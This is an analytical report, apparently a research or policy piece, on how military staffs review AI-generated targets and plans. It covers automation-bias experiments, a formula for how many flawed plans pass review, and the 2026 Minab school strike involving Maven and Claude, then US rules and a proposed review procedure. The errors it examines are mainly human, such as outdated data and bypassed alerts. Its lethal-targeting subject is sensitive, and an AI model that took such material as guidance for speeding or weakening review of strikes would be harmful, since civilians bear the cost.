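Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler gave military personnel a more serious decision. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they ran two experiments with a close replica they had built of an AI system used in military targeting. According to their summary, quoted by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli personnel took part. The question in the University of Haifa's earlier project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was whether people would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations.

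*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The study found no automation bias. The gap between the human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information, which a reader who commented on Schneier's post describes as three points of source data for each proposed strike.

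The experiments show that participants preferred one source of advice over another, but do not show that they made mistakes. An officer who refuses a strike likely to kill many civilians may be right, whether a person or a machine proposed it. An officer who approves such a strike because a colleague recommended it may be trusting the colleague too much.

Reports from the war in Gaza suggest the opposite. Serhan (2024) wrote in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm* that Israeli officers said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggested targets. Another of Schneier's readers noticed that *Black Box Warfare* itself cites reports of operators approving targets in as little as 20 seconds, and wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and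 that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

These accounts are less contradictory than they look, because the conditions differ. Participants in an experiment consider a limited number of strikes with nobody waiting for the answer, while an officer on duty may have a queue of targets and orders about how much checking to do. The experiments show what people in the same forces do when they are free to hesitate. Shereshevsky himself warns against reading too much into a single study.

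### Australian trainees with labelled video

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner remotely controlling a weapon to protect a patrol. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached, and the trainee either clicked a mouse to fire or let the clip run out. The rules allowed trainees to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

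Some clips carried labels like those object-recognition software puts on a screen, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one set of clips it was either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used the usual kind of statistical model for such choices, their results imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when it was a rifle, but only about 29 percent when it was a camera. Most of the errors would then have been shots at someone holding a camera. Correct labels could have prevented some of these shots, but the trainees seem to have made little use of them.

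Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and suggest that this led some to ignore the labels altogether. They also think people put more trust in what they can see for themselves. Enthusiasts and critics of military AI both commonly assume that soldiers will pay attention to the software at all. The experiment casts doubt on that assumption, though it was small enough to have missed a modest effect.

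### What explanations change

More detail about each strike made the Israeli personnel as willing to act on a program's information as on an officer's. That helps if they accept more good advice, but does harm if they also accept more bad advice. According to the researchers' summary, explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be the better result. Confirming this would require separate acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations.

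The National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI program gave more explainable recommendations. But people who rated themselves as experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated programs. A commander who judged these programs by how much the staff liked them might withdraw one that was helping.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question a program's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

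The flight-planning experiment suggests that a useful explanation would state the assumption most likely to be wrong, which in that case was that the forecast was exact. The program could also have told the pilots, truthfully, that its eastern route was the shortest one free of forecast turbulence and rain, but this would have made the route sound better without exposing its weakness. In a deployment plan, the assumption to state might be how many tons a port could clear each day.

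### From aircraft pictures to plans

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | How people could check the advice | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | Compare routes against weather maps | Pilots who chose a poor route |
| Kahn and colleagues | Look at the picture again | Changes from a first answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Read the information supplied | Willingness to approve, by source |
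| Dobos and colleagues | Watch the video | Correct decisions to fire or hold fire |

The cadets and the Australian trainees could check the advice against something in front of them, and they mostly stuck to their own judgement. The Israeli personnel had to rely on information from someone else, so its source understandably mattered more to them. Collateral damage also made them warier of the program, whereas a wrong answer about an aircraft picture hurt nobody. Participants ranged from students with a few years' training to pilots with thousands of flying hours. But experience may matter less than expected, since Layton and colleagues saw no apparent link between pilots' flying experience and their performance.

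A planner reviewing an AI-made course of action is in a different position from all of these people except, perhaps, the pilots. A plan has hundreds of parts and no known right answer, whereas an aircraft picture has one right answer, which the researcher knows. The staff can also change a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that calibrated trust is a useful goal only for well-defined problems, whose options and possible outcomes are known. In one example, a hiker asks a program which of two paths is shorter. The program answers correctly, but the shorter path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The hiker's trust in the program was justified, but the hiker hadn't asked about what mattered most. In problems like this, much of the difficulty is deciding what the goals and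 options are. The paper offers no experiment of its own, but its argument fits USTRANSCOM's 1990 estimate for the heavy divisions in Germany, which may have been correct for an immediate start that never happened.

Much of a plan nevertheless consists of well-defined claims, such as a ship's speed, a bridge's weight limit or the number of aircraft at a base. The target-identification studies are a reasonable guide to how staff officers will treat such claims when they can look up the answer. They are a much weaker guide to whether a staff will notice that a plan attacks the wrong objective or omits a reserve. The flight-planning experiment comes closest to that problem. Its most worrying result is that people can still accept a program's poor suggestion after searching for alternatives, but this is based on a handful of pilots.

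### How many flawed plans get through

How often reviewers catch bad plans is only one of the things that determine how many of the accepted plans are flawed. It also depends on how many of the program's plans are sound to begin with. Let *a* be the share of plans that are sound, *r1* the share of sound plans that reviewers accept, and *r0* the share of flawed plans that they accept. Then:

share of accepted plans that are flawed = (1 − *a*)*r0* / [*a*·*r1* + (1 − *a*)*r0*]

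The top line counts the flawed plans that get through, and the bottom line counts everything the reviewers accept.

Suppose a program writes 1,000 plans, of which 970 are sound and 30 are flawed, matching the 97 percent that the best DASH-3 tool scored for viable options. Reviewers accept 98 percent of the sound plans, or about 951. If they also accept 30 percent of the flawed plans, 9 get through, and 0.9 percent of the accepted plans are flawed. If they accept 90 percent of the flawed plans, 27 get through, and the share rises to 2.8 percent. With no review it would be 3 percent, so reviewers who accept 90 percent of the flawed plans barely reduce it.

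The careful reviewers accept 96.0 percent of all plans and the careless ones 97.8 percent. A commander would have trouble telling the two groups apart from a staff's records, although the careless reviewers let through three times as many flawed plans.

A low raw acceptance rate is as uninformative as a high one. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32 percent of the suggestions from an AI route planner called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. They may have picked out the best third or rejected many good routes. The airline later licensed the software, so it evidently found the accepted suggestions useful.

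The formula treats *a* and *r0* as independent, but people's checking habits probably link them. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Parasuraman's volunteers had behaved similarly. A planner who has checked 50 plans and found nothing wrong has less reason to look hard at the next one and less practice in recognising a flaw.

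This can cancel much of the benefit of a better program. The figures below assume that reviewers always accept 98 percent of sound plans.

| Program and reviewers | Flawed plans written, per 1,000 | Flawed plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sound, careful reviewers (*r0* = 0.3) | 100 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 97% sound, careful reviewers (*r0* = 0.3) | 30 | 9 | 0.9% |
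| 97% sound, careless reviewers (*r0* = 0.9) | 30 | 27 | 2.8% |

If the program improves and the reviewers stay careful, the number of flawed plans that get through falls from 30 to 9. If the reviewers relax as the program improves, the number falls only to 27, and they catch just 3 flawed plans for every 1,000 plans they review, down from 70.

No experiment has measured *r0* for a staff reviewing complete military plans. The West Point rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent are poor substitutes because they include only people who changed their answer to match wrong advice, and leave out anyone who had already given the same wrong answer. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which is very different from working for months with a program that is nearly always right. In the flight-planning trap, *r0* was 40 percent for pilots who saw the suggestion immediately, but with ten pilots and one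 bad route, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

The formula also gives every flaw the same weight. One of the 27 flawed plans might have a convoy arriving an hour late, and another might route a convoy over a bridge that cannot carry it. A reviewer who catches the bridge error but misses several late convoys may have a worse *r0* than a colleague who does the reverse, and still be the better reviewer.

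## AI-generated target options in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command called its campaign Operation Epic Fury and used the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted targeting program, to suggest and rank targets. On the first morning, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children.

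Officials have spoken a good deal about the campaign's speed and have said that people made the final decisions. They do not appear to have published how many of Maven's suggestions reviewers rejected, or how many accepted suggestions were wrong.

### From intelligence data to an approved strike

The software company Palantir built Maven, which takes its name from an earlier Pentagon AI project. The system combines images and data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

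The main steps run roughly as follows.

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks out possible targets in the data | Analysts judge what is really there |
| Locate and rank | Gives coordinates and an order of importance | Staff nominate targets |
| Match to a weapon | Helps choose the weapon | Planners settle the details of the strike |
| Show | Puts the information on a dashboard | Legal advisers review the target and a commander approves it |
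| Assess | Helps evaluate the result | Analysts estimate the damage |

Most of the software column comes from the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The entry on using Maven to help choose weapons comes from senior US officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The last column shows how the work is supposed to be divided. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually approves a target, though sensitive targets may go higher, and that the process is the same whether AI or a person proposed the target. It is less clear who accepted or rejected Maven's suggestions at the earlier steps during Epic Fury.

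Many targets come from existing records rather than new detections. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy sites, each with an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A deployment database similarly relies on units to update each movement requirement. A program that ranks sites from such a list may rank them sensibly and still pass on a label that is years out of date.

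Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The 2026 version may well have been better, but even perfect recognition of objects in images would not establish what a building is used for.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Before the war, the best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency came from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Probasco, write that the corps used Maven with 20 people and performed about as well as the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which needed more than 2,000 support staff.

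The two headcounts may not cover the same work. The figure for 2003 includes supporting staff, while the 20 were presumably the people at the corps who used the program. Others still had to collect the imagery, maintain the software and update the target database. A fair comparison would count the people doing those jobs in both periods.

Kahn and colleagues also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100, this may be a second saving or the same one restated. "Comparable" performance could refer to the number of targets, the speed or the accuracy, and an efficient cell could match the old one in number and speed while making more mistakes.

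The kind of target also matters. A time-critical cell deals with targets that may soon move, such as a missile launcher on a road, so most of its job is finding them quickly. The school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and someone needed to check an old record. The corps's figures don't show how many people that kind of check takes.

### What Central Command did with Maven and Claude

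Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made the clearest official statement on 11 March. He said that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data, and that these could cut work from hours or days to seconds. He added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He did not say how long those people spent on each target or what they looked at.

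Most of the detail comes from reporters. Sources told the Post that Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance while the military was planning for a possible strike on Iran. The American version of Maven ran partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. The New York Times, in an article the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reported that Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets. Semafor describes Maven as taking in pieces of data from language models. The narrower descriptions from the Times and Semafor are probably safer to rely on. They are compatible with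 the Post's account, in which Maven suggests targets and Claude processes classified information for it, but none of the three establishes what Claude contributed to any particular target.

The figures for volume also need some care, because some count targets and others count strikes, and one target can take several strikes.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Press reporting, cited by Kane and Chaudhry |
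| 5,500 targets hit by 11 March | Central Command figure in the Post |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | Pentagon data, cited by Kane and Chaudhry |
| 5,000 targets in a single day | A book, *Project Maven*, cited by Kane and Chaudhry |

If Central Command hit the first 1,000 targets on the opening day, it averaged about 410 a day over the next 11 days. The average for the whole campaign was about 340 strikes a day. The claim of 5,000 in one day probably describes how many targets the software can process. It can hardly describe bombs dropped on Iran, since it is nearly as many targets as the command hit in the first 12 days.

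The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the total at 13,500 strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them. The news report it links to for this is dated 20 March, more than two weeks before the 38 days ended. "Supported" is also vague, since it could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that someone displayed the target in Maven after finding it another way.

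The administration was also replacing Claude, having fallen out with Anthropic over the limits the company set on the model's use. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight. An analyst who had learned during March where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn where its successor tended to go wrong.

### How long reviewers had

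One commander almost certainly did not approve 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which would have allowed 86 seconds for each, without sleep. Several people can share approvals, and much of the list existed before the war. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. By 11 March they had hit about 8,900 targets between them. If "thousands" meant 3,000 hours, that would average about 20 minutes a target, while 9,000 hours would average about an hour.

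Some targets got much less attention than this average. The planners added hundreds of sites in the last weeks before the attack. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets might not have had an updated review, given the speed and scale of the operation. The military was also sending extra analysts to vet targets as conditions changed, which suggests that commanders knew they were short of reviewers.

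The military had fewer people than before to look specifically for civilians. A programme the Pentagon launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer study of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Many of these officials presumably supported the programme, which may have influenced their judgement, but checking for schools was close to its main purpose.

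Israel's use of AI in Gaza had already started an argument about how long people spent reviewing targets. Its military used a program called Lavender to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Reviewers reportedly took as little as 20 seconds per target. Kahn and colleagues doubt that reviews were so short and stress how much certainty Israeli commanders required.

That dispute matters for assigning responsibility, but both explanations can be true. If a commander accepts a program's suggestions when they are at least 90 percent likely to be right, up to ten in every hundred can be expected to be wrong. A reviewer can remove those only with enough time and with information the program did not use. Reviewing the same data for longer may help very little.

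### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in a building that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. According to the Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015. The school had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. According to Airwars's summary of Reuters' findings, it had a website with photographs of its pupils and was listed in a local business directory.

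Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, which makes a stray missile unlikely. The evidence for American responsibility includes missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. Just Security notes that the United States was the only country in the conflict known to use that missile. Iranian officials first put the death toll at 168, but a local prosecutor reduced it to 156 in April. Airwars reached its own figure by matching names against independent sources.

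Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported a military inquiry's preliminary finding that the United States had hit the school by mistake while attacking the base. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. Under the rules, intelligence officers were supposed to check old DIA data against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the government's satellite images. The DIA had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy.

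It isn't clear what the officers thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said it was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later sources mentioned a naval base. These descriptions could all apply to parts of one compound, or different records may have conflicted.

CNN reported in July, citing three sources, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were alerts, built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, that prompted users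 to verify the intelligence again.

Semafor observed in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old images with new ones. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders had been given a reason, though they may not have been warned about this building in particular. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, the commanders could not have used it to identify the few that had become schools or clinics, and re-checking all of them would have meant starting the war with a shorter target list.

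The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes a more specific warning from an analyst who noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The note was in a tool that was not linked to the target database, so the people preparing the strike never saw it. The Decoder also reports that the imagery was seven years old. Images from about 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. If that is correct, old images alone do not explain the mistake, because someone still needed to look at them and change the label.

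Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that working with outdated imagery was common. He said a targeting officer therefore has more work to do after getting an image and the first intelligence on a site. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine.

The timing makes the missing check harder to excuse. The missiles arrived within about an hour and a half of the first attacks, so commanders had probably approved the target before the war began. They were under pressure to finish the target list, but they did not have to act before an enemy escaped.

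### Whether AI contributed

| Possible contribution | Public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Preliminary military finding, reported by several news organisations | Strong |
| Failure of human review | Duty to verify old data; anonymous accounts of bypassed warnings | Fairly strong |
| Maven's output | Second-hand report that it recommended the site | Unresolved |
| Claude's output | General role within Maven, with no public link to this target | Not established |

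Investigators examined whether AI models or other programs were to blame, but the Pentagon has not released their conclusion. Semafor's sources said in March that people, not AI, were at fault. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting and that he believed a person had made the final decision.

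Those three statements are consistent. Maven could have recommended the site because the database listed it as military, and a person could then have approved it without checking. In that case the program repeated an error that people had left in the data, and may have made the error look more reliable by ranking the site highly. A former senior official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades.

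None of these accounts provides evidence that AI played a more direct role by examining recent images of the school and wrongly classifying it as a military building. The report that officers created the coordinates from DIA data suggests that it did not, although they may have used Maven while doing so.

AI may also have contributed indirectly. If Maven let the staff prepare targets faster than analysts could verify them, more old entries reached a commander unchecked. One of the Post's sources thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at Central Command. This is plausible, but to test it, investigators would need to know how long the list would have been without Maven and how many entries the analysts re-checked. Commanders who wanted a long list on the first day could have skipped the same checks with older software.

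People reportedly ignored a program's correct warning, so "automation bias" also seems a poor description of the failure. The platform made one useful check, and the commanders had the authority to override it.

### The agentic tool reported in June 2026

On 28 June, Defense One published *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), which describes a newer kind of targeting software built around AI agents. The report also mentions continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them. The title presents the speed as a goal. The report appeared almost three months after the 38-day campaign, and it is not evidence that Central Command used the tool during it or that the tool had worked in combat.

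In the process described above, an analyst can stop a bad target between detection and ranking, or between ranking and the choice of a weapon. An AI agent could carry out several of those steps in a row and present the commander with a finished option. The commander would still make the final decision, but fewer people would have looked at the target first. As Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough.

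An agent could also do checks that people skip. It could look up the date of every image, search other databases for notes like the analyst's 2019 note, and hold back any site with a playground. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. Such checks will help only if someone has to deal with the warnings before the target can go forward.

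### How errors come to light

Deployment planners and targeting staffs can both work from an entry that has been wrong for years. What happens next is very different.

| | Deployment or airlift error | Targeting error |
|---|---|---|
| When it shows | Often when an aircraft or load turns up in the wrong place | Sometimes only after the strike, if somebody checks who was there |
| Whether staff can reverse it | Usually, at a cost in time, money or other cargo | Before launch; afterwards they cannot undo the deaths |
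| Who learns of it first | The unit, the aircrew or the customer | Survivors, local people and journalists |

When a chartered airliner flew to Shaw Air Force Base in 1990 and there were no passengers to pick up, everyone at the airfield could see that the deployment entry was wrong. The flight was wasted, but the next one could be sent elsewhere. People use deployment entries often enough to find and correct many of the errors. The entry for the building in Minab could stay wrong for about ten years without inconveniencing anyone at Central Command, because nobody acted on it until the day of the strike.

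The contrast is one of degree. An airlift planner may never discover that a better schedule existed, and a battalion's late arrival at a battle can also cost lives. A targeting officer can cancel a strike before launch. But a planner who schedules flights every day gets much more warning of poor data than a targeting officer does.

A precise weapon can hide a mistake in choosing the target. In the first stages of a battle damage assessment, analysts check whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. A missile that lands exactly on a building chosen by mistake passes this check. Determining later whether the building should have been a target requires different evidence and often a different team.

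A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated American responsibility. The third stage, in which analysts review all the available intelligence on a strike, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. An official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but one of the sources said both could have been done at the same time.

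The DIA usually carries out that third review, and it had reason to be wary. In 2025 its assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the country's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One of CNN's sources connected this to the decision in 2026, but the connection is an inference.

The investigating officer sent a report to Central Command in April. According to CNN's sources, the command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had said in interviews, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid the same mistake. The official who defended the delay said the failures went back years and needed more study. The findings were still unpublished in late October. In 1990, by contrast, a unit whose aircraft failed to arrive could phone the airlift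 command to complain.

Without that kind of feedback, the staff cannot easily learn how far to trust the program or the database. Outsiders can sometimes compare results over a longer period. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the technology arrived. More strikes or looser rules could also explain the rise, so it does not show that the software was the cause.

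There is also no reliable count of mistaken strikes in Iran. In May, Cooper told Congress that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 incidents listed in a newspaper article. He said that only the one in Minab matched an American strike and that the other 38 had not involved American munitions. He still described the Minab school as being on an active IRGC base. His answer covers the incidents journalists had found, but it does not rule out unreported mistakes among the 13,000 strikes.

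## Rules and procedures for reviewing AI-made plans

No American law or public Pentagon directive appears to set out how a staff must review a plan written by an AI tool. Senator Mark Kelly complained to defence officials in 2026 that Congress had set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations of any kind, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy covers weapons, and its wider AI policies deal more with testing and accountability than with reviewing particular plans.

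### Planning software and the weapons directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," so a program that only drafts a deployment plan or a course of action falls outside it.

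Targeting software is a closer case. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking the selected ones, which is close to what Maven does, but only when they are functions of a weapon system. Maven shows options on a screen and people order the strike separately, so the directive probably does not cover it either.

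If the directive did cover such software, the Pentagon would have to test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes. Staff would have to be able to audit its data sources, and users would need training in its limits. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them. This is the strictest safeguard, but it would probably not apply to the software, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt and a tool that leaves the choice to a person resembles those. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the approvals when the military need is urgent.

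On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Defense Secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite that shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so outsiders can still read only the 2023 text.

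Specialists disagree about how much to change the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised." *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software-run kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would cover targeting software but presumably not a program that schedules ships.

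### Wider policies and the 2027 defence bills

Trump's memorandum covers AI throughout the national security agencies, including planning tools. Agencies must test the systems they adopt and make sure that no company can disable or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The second rule matters to reviewers because an unannounced update can change a model's weaknesses. The Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods, some of which may stay secret.

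Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum leaves accountability with the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum's clause on commanders makes them answerable for obligations such as privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention whether a plan is sound.

The five AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 are more relevant to reviewing plans. The 2023 directive applies them to weapons, but their wording covers all of the department's AI. They require staff to understand a tool well enough for their role, and each tool to have well-defined uses and be tested for them. These requirements are a poor fit for language models, because people use the same model for many jobs and its developers keep changing it. A test of how well a model summarises orders reveals little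 about how well it estimates travel times.

The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding, but endorsing governments agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, to test systems throughout their working lives, and to train users well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. These commitments are not limited to weapons, so they also apply to planning software.

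The Pentagon may be some way from meeting the training commitment. Its AI chief told Congress in May that the department's general AI platform had more than 1.2 million users and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). That is about 2.5 percent of the users, although others may have been trained elsewhere.

Congress could close the gap in the weapons directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the rules to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The clause names operational planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called it a "big change." He said that in conventional planning, people with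 different expertise check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI program reached its decision.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version of the bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the systems the bill covers would have to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a program that only drafts plans. By 15 October, the full House had passed its bill but the Senate text was still the committee's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Either set of rules could still change or disappear before a bill becomes law.

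### A review in six steps

Until Congress or the Pentagon sets out a procedure, a staff can build one from what worked and what failed in earlier operations. Suppose an AI tool drafts a plan to open a field hospital on the ninth day of an operation, and the hospital's 60 trucks have to cross a bridge.

The staff first freeze the inputs. They save one copy of the data, note the model version, and record when someone last confirmed each important entry. The daily freezes of August 1990 served a similar purpose. In this case, the staff can see from the dates that the bridge's weight limit is three years old, but not whether it is still right.

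Next they test the plan's feasibility with a program that works independently of the language model. The draft allows 30 minutes for the convoy to cross the bridge. If the trucks have to cross one at a time and each needs two minutes, the crossing will take two hours, and the program will catch the mistake. But if the program uses the same outdated weight limit as the draft, it will approve a crossing on a bridge that cannot carry the trucks.

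An accountable officer then confirms the few facts the plan depends on with people who know them first-hand. She telephones the engineers at the bridge, much as airlift planners telephoned units in 1990, and learns that flood damage has cut its weight limit from 40 tons to 20, too low for the loaded trucks, which weigh 25 tons. She signs her name to the new limit itself, because a signature on the whole plan would not show which facts she had checked.

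The staff reroute the convoy by a longer road, which delays the opening to the tenth day. They record the change, its author, the time and the reason. DART's change log left out the author. The reason matters as much as the author, because an officer who later sees the long route without an explanation may mistake it for an error and change it back to the bridge.

Planners also keep the previous approved version in case a change causes worse trouble elsewhere. They need a list of everyone who has received the plan, because restoring the old file does not call back trucks that have already left. They also need people who have recently planned a convoy without the tool, in case it fails.

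Finally, they report the wrong weight limit to the office that keeps the road data and the 30-minute crossing to the tool's developers. An analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab never reached the people preparing the strike, so each report needs a named recipient who has to reply.

The times below are rough estimates for a plan of this size.

| Step | Cost in time | How it can become a formality |
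|---|---|---|
| Fix and date the inputs | Minutes, though real changes then have to wait | Staff give old entries a new date without checking them |
| Test feasibility | Minutes to hours, mostly to prepare the data | Staff adjust the settings until the plan passes |
| Confirm key facts | About five minutes a call, if someone answers | The caller reads out the expected answer and asks for a yes |
| Record changes | Under a minute each | Every entry gives "commander's direction" as the reason |
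| Keep a rollback and a manual fallback | Little on the day, but perhaps a day for each rehearsal | The staff rehearse with a plan they already know |
| Report errors | A few minutes each | Nobody answers, so people stop reporting |

These checks are also a formality if a plan can fail one and still go ahead unchanged. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence. A staff could require a named officer to resolve each warning or accept the risk in writing, but this would work only if there were few enough warnings for the officer to read them.

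### Forty options in 20 minutes

Checking 40 options at three minutes each takes 120 reviewer-minutes, so if the commander needs an answer in 20 minutes, the staff need at least six reviewers. They may need seven, because six people checking six options each will finish only 36 in 18 minutes. They can check the last four in the remaining two minutes only if more than one person can work on the same option.

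Three minutes is enough to look over an option but not to make a telephone call about it. But many of the facts worth a call, such as whether an airfield is open, are common to all the options. If the staff spend the first five minutes confirming those facts, they have 15 left, enough for eight reviewers to check five options each.

Few staffs can spare eight people for this, so checking fewer options usually makes more sense. If a feasibility program first eliminates 28 of the 40, two people can check the other 12 in 18 minutes. The program may reject a good option because of bad data, so someone should occasionally look through the rejected options. The staff could also ask the tool for only six options, which one reviewer could check. Some tools in the Air Force's July 2025 experiment produced about 300 options per problem, and checking all of those in 20 minutes would take 45 people.

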